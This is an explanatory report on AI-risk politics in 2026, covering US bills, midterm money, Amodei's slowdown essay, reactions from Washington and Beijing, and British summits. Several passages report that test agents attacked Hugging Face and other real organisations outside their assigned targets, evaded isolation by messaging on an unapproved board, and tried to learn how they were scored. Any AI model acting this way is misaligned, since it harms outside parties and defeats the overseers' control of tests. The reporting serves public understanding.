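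The idea of blocking state AI laws returned in 2026. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, told Raw Story, "I'm normally a states' rights girl," but said AI needed some uniform protection (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would set national safety guidelines and stop states from regulating AI developers. This version at least offers something in exchange for the state laws, but whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the guidelines compare with the rules they would replace.

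California and New York have the main state laws on frontier AI developers. California's, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish risk plans and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on the largest developers and gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. According to Raw Story, legislators had introduced AI proposals of some kind in all 50 states and passed some in 38, counting all types of AI law. California, New York and Colorado had also relaxed some of their requirements after the industry objected.

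### From compulsory tests to a ban

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked executive order. The Department of Energy would run a programme to test these systems for loss of control and other dangers. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request, and anyone who deployed such a system without taking part in the programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

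This bill would make participation compulsory, whereas the review in Trump's order of June 2026 is voluntary. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, do badly and still release the model, unless Congress used the results to write a stricter law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by the midterms.

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced a much more far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary from Sanders's office, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence everywhere. A 2023 open letter had also demanded a pause. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats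 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The ban would apply to systems that could overthrow governments or evade commands to shut down, according to Common Dreams. But a developer may not discover that a model can evade shutdown until after training it. The temporary pause would address this problem better than the ban because it would also stop the training.

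Sanders also sponsored an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Halting construction would slow growth in the supply of computing power, but it also appeals to voters who are mainly concerned about their electricity bills. Support for the act is therefore poor evidence of concern about extinction.

### The week of 8 September 2026

Discussion of catastrophic AI risk had spread unevenly through Congress. At a quiet meeting with experts earlier in 2026, House members asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about sexual images made with AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports, citing Rep. Min's office, that John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared a model with "moral" scruples might stop American forces from killing. His concern was a form of loss of control, but one in which the AI refuses to do harm.

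On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. The warnings came weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By that Friday, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) was describing lawmakers' alarm and quoting a House Democrat who said Congress should "act with urgency".

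Most of the response came on Wednesday 9 September. A Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, lists much of it. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and for the kill switches that Russell had requested in 2023. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session. House Democrats considered creating an AI committee if they won the chamber.

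Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, wrote to Altman that the subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately to ask for information. An investigation can obtain documents and testimony that a voluntary review cannot. But Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, so a Democratic chair will decide whether this one continues.

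Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks the following week, and Geoffrey Hinton briefed lawmakers privately that month. Members may ask more candid questions without cameras, but closed briefings leave no public record of whether anyone changed their mind.

The proposal with the most influential backers was a bill that Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were still drafting. It would address what Thune called "catastrophic risks", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Klobuchar wanted it to make developers work with government experts to test their models. She mentioned nuclear and biological dangers, which are easier to legislate about than a system that evades its operators. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said "This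 is scary stuff" on television and supported the effort.

As the House was about to leave for the election campaign, Democrats led by Sam Liccardo of California asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in session until they had passed AI safeguards. Johnson replied on CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. He did not distinguish between a licensing system and a simple duty to report accidents, though a reporting duty would hardly slow anyone.

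### How many members take the risk seriously?

Two amateur counts give very different totals for 2026. In January, Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) found that roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. Roe had one AI model search for each member's public statements and another score them. The first model found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. Roe's list has 21 people on it. He describes seven of them, including six Republicans, as worried only or mostly about losing to China, which leaves about 14 who had expressed some concern about the technology itself.

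On 19 November, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude did the initial grading. Amram then checked the results for nearly every senator but reviewed the House results less thoroughly.

Concern almost certainly grew between January and November, given the proposals of that September, but it did not necessarily grow eightfold. Roe looked for members who took AGI seriously, while Amram accepted anyone, including newly elected members, with one of his top two grades for statements on catastrophic risk. Lobbying may also have contributed to the increase. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, claims to have given members and their staff more than 100 briefings. Politicians also risk little by posting a statement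 in a week of alarming headlines.

The parties differ more over regulation than over whether the danger exists. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, from June 2026, sorted 256 members by their general attitude to AI. NOTUS based the categories on members' statements and bills, then asked members whether they agreed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. NOTUS moved a dozen Democrats out of the critical group after their staff objected to the label, but almost no Republican office asked for a change. Roe had likewise found that most of the members worried about humanity as a whole were Democrats, though interest in AGI did not clearly differ by party.

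The parties have thus divided over AI, with Democrats generally wanting more rules and Republicans fewer. But Cruz, Luna and Hawley all expressed alarm in September, and Thune helped to write a bill, without breaking with their party. Republicans can still say that AI is dangerous, as long as the proposed remedy does not seem likely to slow American companies down.

### Money in the midterms

Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began in August 2025 with a strategy borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, which was to raise a very large fund and punish a few opponents to discourage the rest. A second network, Public First, opposed it. One of Public First's organisations received half of its $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Both networks therefore drew much of their money from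 people who profit from AI. The table uses totals from a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | light federal regulation | stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
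| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled at the time of the report | 10 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks also competed mainly in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept of official filings up to late October, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

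AI regulation was most clearly at stake in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier developers, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The victory also weakened Leading the Future's support among donors. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to the network, and in October Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it.

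In November, two other politicians who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. Rutinel had made his record on AI central to his campaign. The industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Two pro-industry committees had spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, or $4.1 million according to Bloomberg. Republicans lost across the country that night, so her defeat can't be attributed to AI.

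Far more candidates talked about data centres than about loss of control over AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) credits unease about data centres with helping Sherrod Brown win back a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa become governor of Texas. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Voters who object to data centres because of noise, water use or higher electricity bills may not have thought about extinction.

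Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, raised human extinction in his victory speech. He said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own creation could end humanity. He used the danger to support a populist argument about rich men who expect to survive their mistakes. Ossoff had attended the July 2023 hearing, where the witnesses treated the same danger as a problem for engineers and regulators.

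Candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always agree with its donors either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

### What voters told pollsters

Polls show widespread unease about AI, but most don't specifically measure concern about catastrophe. Someone worried about cheating in schools could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults, and half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* notes that this share was about the same in both parties, unlike in Congress. In NBC's 2026 exit poll, two-thirds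 of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until scientists had proved it safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for this policy. The first option was also easy to choose because the question mentioned no downside to waiting, such as China taking the lead.

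It is harder to tell how many people vote on the issue. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS summarised the polls as showing broad wariness of AI but little sign that voters ranked it among their deciding issues. In exit polling cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The two findings may not contradict each other, because a voter can name several major factors but has to choose between AI and, say, food prices when ranking them. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, and none of these figures shows how many Americans voted because they feared losing control of AI.

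Politicians may respond to public opinion anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear opposing voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the new Senate majority, had said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today".

Any bill still has to pass the Senate, where most legislation needs the votes of 60 of the 100 members to proceed, and then avoid or survive a veto by Trump. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded opponents of the 60-vote rule after the election. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and every other unfinished proposal will lapse when the old Congress ends in January and will have to be reintroduced. Democratic chairs will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas much sooner than Congress could pass a law, and Ed Markey, a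 Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said technology executives would "need to plant new forests" for all the paper.

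## How Washington and Beijing answered the call for a slowdown in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep its best chips away from China. By Monday, Donald Trump had warned that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States, and a Chinese state newspaper had called the plan a scheme to hold China back. Neither side offered terms on which it would slow down.

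### The summer's incidents and the July letter

In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, a group of them attacked Hugging Face, which was not an assigned target. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test scored them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that some agents sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

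Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. These were small cases of loss of control, because the harm was slight and people could still stop the agents.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (AI research done by AI systems) through international coordination. They wanted the means to slow down later, whereas the 2023 pause letter called for an immediate halt. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* explains that those means matter because both countries can slow down without trusting each other if each can check what the other is doing.

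### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which he thinks could advance faster than people's ability to understand it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

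He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while giving companies enough time to make each one safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it.

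His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside specialists, such as METR's, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid such agreements, so the companies would need the government's help.
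3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make bioweapons up to a full pause.

The third of those levels is a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, which Amodei models on SALT, the US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to let people the other trusts into their laboratories.

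### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In a passage that Shultz attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), Amodei wants any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slow down by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and take the risks that the Americans are avoiding. Even if no accident followed, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop Chinese companies from copying American models without permission, and improve security at American laboratories.

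In this plan, the restrictions give American companies time to slow down. In a hypothetical case where they are twelve months ahead, they can use up to twelve months for extra safety work before a Chinese rival catches up. If the chip controls widen the lead to eighteen months, the companies gain another six. Amodei had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

The bargain looks much worse from Beijing. Amodei says that global pacing needs China's cooperation, but he also hopes the restrictions will "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. China would help slow the technology down while falling further behind in it. In return it would get some protection from accidents in American laboratories, which is worth something only if Chinese leaders think such accidents are likely. In KPBS's *Beijing hits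 back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help with safety while it restricts China's access to computing power.

Chinese officials also had reason to doubt that the restrictions were meant for safety, because Anthropic had called for them before it called for a slowdown. In May 2026, Anthropic urged tighter chip controls and action against copying so that democracies would have a "commanding lead" by 2028. It connected this lead with safety, arguing that a close race would be destabilising. In June, Amodei published another essay on AI policy. The Decoder covered it under the headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and a phrase from that headline soon reappeared in Beijing.

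### Three voices from Beijing

The Global Times, a combative state-run newspaper, published an editorial on Sunday 13 September. According to KPBS, it described Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributed the phrase to Xi Jinping, but it came from the newspaper, which can use much harsher language than a head of state.

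A separate report in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, focused on Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic's business, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that exaggerating AI's power and danger raises technology companies' valuations and makes them look like strategic assets. The commercial motive is plausible, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, a company can profit from a warning that is true, and a slowdown would also delay Anthropic's own products.

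Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on Monday. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him in official English as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only obstruct global AI governance and served no one's interest. He called for open and inclusive AI development "for good and for all".

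Guo's Chinese wording is more specific than "fear-mongering". *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (朱 and 王, 2026), a state television report, quotes him as criticising people who spread "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*, 威胁叙事) of every kind. It says the question was about American companies' claims that China's AI threatens the United States, and it does not mention the proposed slowdown. Guo was therefore objecting to the portrayal of China as a threat. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous or say whether China would consider slowing down.

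Amodei was asking for limits on the most capable models, but at the same briefing Guo promoted Xi's offer to give other countries easier access to Chinese models. Xi had spent the weekend in New Delhi at a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), he proposed an initiative there on open-source, inclusive AI and promised that China would help to build an open-source community for the group.

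### The state-security minister's warning

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI the same weekend. His ministry runs much of China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence work. He warned that "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" could use AI to threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security", according to KPBS. He wrote that certain countries and organisations could now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He added that foreign spies were using AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information.

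The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* that Chen, the Chinese minister, said in his essay that people were using AI models as weapons. His examples included Claude, made by Amodei's company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks", as translated in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

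Chen was probably not answering Amodei, though news reports presented their essays side by side. Amodei published his on Saturday. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) dates Chen's essay to the same day, while KPBS dates it to Sunday. Chen's essay appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a state journal, and a minister's article for such a journal usually takes longer than a day to prepare.

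Chen's essay is still the best evidence from that weekend that a senior Chinese official takes the dangers of AI seriously. He was worried about misuse by China's enemies, including attempts to influence what Chinese people think. In the reported passages, he did not warn that agents might escape their operators, which was the main lesson Amodei drew from the summer. A government with Chen's worries would want stronger defences and its own powerful models, and might see a slowdown as a way to preserve America's advantage in hacking.

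### Trump's replies

Trump first answered on Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". KPBS reports that on Monday he described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. TVN24 reports that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

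That guardrail works only if somebody tells the president about a danger. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do so, but without them the president has to rely on the company to report its own failure.

Trump may also have been thinking of the stock market. TVN24 cites The Guardian's observation that he is especially sensitive to share prices, and shares in AI companies had fallen after the warnings. According to The New Indian Express, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper answered by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. JD Vance in Washington, who suspected a "Trojan Horse", and the scholar Xiao Qian in Beijing both accused Amodei of much the same thing.

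Amodei had taken care to agree with the administration about China, endorsing Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". But if an American lead matters that much, there is less reason to risk any of it by slowing down. Trump accepted Bessent's premise and concluded that the United States should not slow down at all.

### The dispute over copied models

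A dispute over the copying of American AI models had made the essay's timing worse. A few days before it appeared, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the stronger model's skills for much less than they originally cost to develop.

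China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said many AI companies used distillation and that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", KPBS reported. The technique is common, and a company may freely distil its own models, but that does not answer the accusation that Chinese developers had taken capabilities from other companies' models without permission. Shultz, an American, considers distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

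The dispute affects how far a slowdown would set the United States back relative to China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models. Trump's warning that China would race past assumes that those developers can make most of the progress by themselves, but his own agencies' advisory suggests that at least some of them have been relying on American work.

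Amodei's proposed crackdown on copying complicates this argument. It would probably widen the American lead at first, but it would also push Chinese companies to develop their own methods. An American slowdown would then do less to slow them.

### The risk, the remedy and the messenger

A government can reject a warning because it doubts the danger, dislikes the proposed solution or distrusts the person giving the warning. Washington's and Beijing's replies differed most on the danger.

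| | The risk | The remedy | The messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun | did not dispute it | rejected confrontation with China; did not address the slowdown | did not attack Amodei personally |
| Global Times | quoted an expert who said companies exaggerate it | rejected it as containment | accused Amodei of commercial motives |
| Chen Yixin (probably not a reply) | affirmed it, as misuse by China's enemies | wanted a Chinese system of prevention | cited Anthropic's model as a threat |
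| Donald Trump | called fear of AI a hoax | rejected a slowdown | called the campaign a conspiracy |

Trump rejected all three, at least in public. Yet on 29 September he signed the White House accord, whose outside auditors resemble a weaker version of Amodei's first step. He could accept that because it did not require any company to slow down. China's government objected mainly to the remedy, especially the restrictions on China. Despite the quarrel over the essay, it reached a modest agreement with Washington later that month to set up the incident channel.

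Distrust of Anthropic in China goes beyond officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) discusses a widely shared blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September. Liu expected AI to match his skill at writing specialised code within a year. He wrote that competitors would make the same progress even if he delayed his own company's work, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Amodei similarly argues that Americans cannot stop alone, but Liu was worried about his career and about a few companies controlling the best AI. He especially did not want Anthropic to be one of them.

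### Could the plan have left China's chips alone?

Sun Chenghao, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University, argues that talk of safety fails once the other side reads it as geopolitics. A freelance policy adviser makes a similar point about Amodei's wording in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The adviser thinks it unrealistic to call China authoritarian and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

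The New Indian Express makes a related argument using a mathematical model of a two-player race, from researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to overtake. The newspaper thinks Amodei assumes China would behave this way. But in the model, the second player stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Evidence about what happened in July might therefore restrain Chinese laboratories more than export controls would. Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

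The usual reply is that Washington would never accept a slowdown without limits on China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said days earlier that rushed regulation would lose the race. Bauschard (2026) criticises Amodei in *The Race to What?* but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He doubts that anyone has explained what a "lead" in AI consists of or how it would produce military domination. He also warns that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late.

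The reply is probably right about Congress, where members of both parties want to stay ahead of China. It is less convincing about Trump, who had already loosened the limits on chip sales to China. He rejected the slowdown even though Amodei had paired it with stricter controls, so the pairing lost Amodei goodwill in Beijing without winning over the president. Dropping the controls might not have persuaded China either, because Chinese companies would still have been asked to stop catching up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly supported the essay but did not comment specifically on its proposals about China, according to TVN24.

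Amodei turned to American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, observes that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly and seems to believe that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

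## Britain, the European Union and Australia

Neither the United States nor China has a national law that requires developers to test frontier models for loss of control. The European Union has had rules on this since August 2025, and Australia promised some in November 2026. Britain still has none, although its prime minister spoke about the danger in 2023 more plainly than most leaders have since.

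### Sunak's warning

Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and that the easy speech would have been about its opportunities. The transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI* records the dangers he then described. He said AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists spread fear, and help criminals with fraud and cyberattacks. In the least likely and most extreme cases, he said, "humanity could lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He also quoted the 2023 extinction statement. That day the government published its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, which Sunak called a highly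 unusual step.

The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) went further than Sunak had, because the statement he quoted is about how much attention the risk of extinction deserves, not how likely extinction is. Sunak said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet and that he did not want to be alarmist. Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) still mocked him, suggesting the nickname "Dr Doom".

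Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, so that the companies would no longer be the only ones checking their own work. Testing before regulating was reasonable in 2023, but it meant that the most alarming speech on AI by any British prime minister imposed no duty on any company.

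### What the countries at Bletchley agreed to

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That day the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Australia, published a joint declaration (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, Reuters). The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

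Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had all agreed AI posed a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity". The Bletchley Declaration itself is more cautious, since a catastrophic harm could be a large cyberattack that most of humanity survives. The forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noticed this at the time and graded the wording at about B+ because it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, but considered the list of signatories very good. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) saw an international consensus that future systems could do catastrophic harm if developers neglected safety. He also welcomed the passage that gives frontier AI developers a "particularly strong responsibility".

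More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity because it concentrated on remote dangers and left out the people whom AI was already affecting at work. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a related point in London on the opening day, when she asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Her question extends "existential" to almost any serious harm, and a government that used the word this way could no longer tell which problems threatened everyone. But she was right that officials who think only about extinction may overlook people whom existing systems are hurting.

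The dispute over inviting China was sharper. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control. Sunak replied in his Royal Society speech that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended for China and signed the declaration. He stressed that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, an argument Beijing was already making against American chip controls.

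Sunak partly met his critics' demands. China took part on the first day and endorsed the declaration's description of the danger, but it was not a party to the second day's agreement, under which a smaller group of governments and several Western companies planned to test models before release. The Institute of Export & International Trade quotes Sunak as saying that the "world's greatest AI powers" had agreed on the urgency of understanding the risks. The declaration went little further. It is not a treaty, and it did not require any signatory to change its laws.

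### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

Britain had meant Bletchley to be the first of a series. Chambers (2023) reported plans for a virtual summit co-hosted by South Korea within six months and another summit in France. The title of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 no longer included the word "safety", but sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made safety commitments there. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

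France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. JD Vance told governments there to stop hand-wringing about safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Fifteen months earlier, Britain had been persuading China to sign a text on AI. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and put more emphasis on what AI could do for developing countries.

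Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because, a government spokesperson said, it was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The government denied that it was following Washington. The refusal did not necessarily mean that Britain had abandoned its earlier warnings. People worried about catastrophic risk also had reason to dislike the statement, which contained much less about extreme dangers than the Bletchley Declaration did. But Britain did not propose a stronger text, and it had just published a plan for spreading AI quickly through the economy.

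Three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also continued to study loss of control. Kyle had therefore dropped some everyday harms and kept the catastrophic ones, whereas the press usually used "a retreat from safety" to mean nearly the opposite.

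Britain retreated on legislation. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the intention that July, but no bill appeared.

### Parliament takes the subject back

The campaign group ControlAI has used that unkept promise to recruit members of Parliament. It asks them to sign a statement, reproduced in its *Campaign Statement*, whose key sentence is "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Signatories also say that Britain can obtain AI's benefits and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. ControlAI itself wants a ban, but the statement does not call for one, so a Labour member can sign it without asking for more than the party has already offered voters.

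By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and made up between 6 and 7 percent of the two houses' combined membership. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's own website gives only "100+". The signatories include Sunak's former AI minister Viscount Camrose, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, and members of Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

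Staff wrote to members they did not know and asked for a meeting, and more than 160 meetings produced the 125 names. Members seem to have found the case easy to accept once they heard it, though those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to it than those who ignored the letter. Signing is also a small commitment, since it doesn't oblige anyone to vote against their party.

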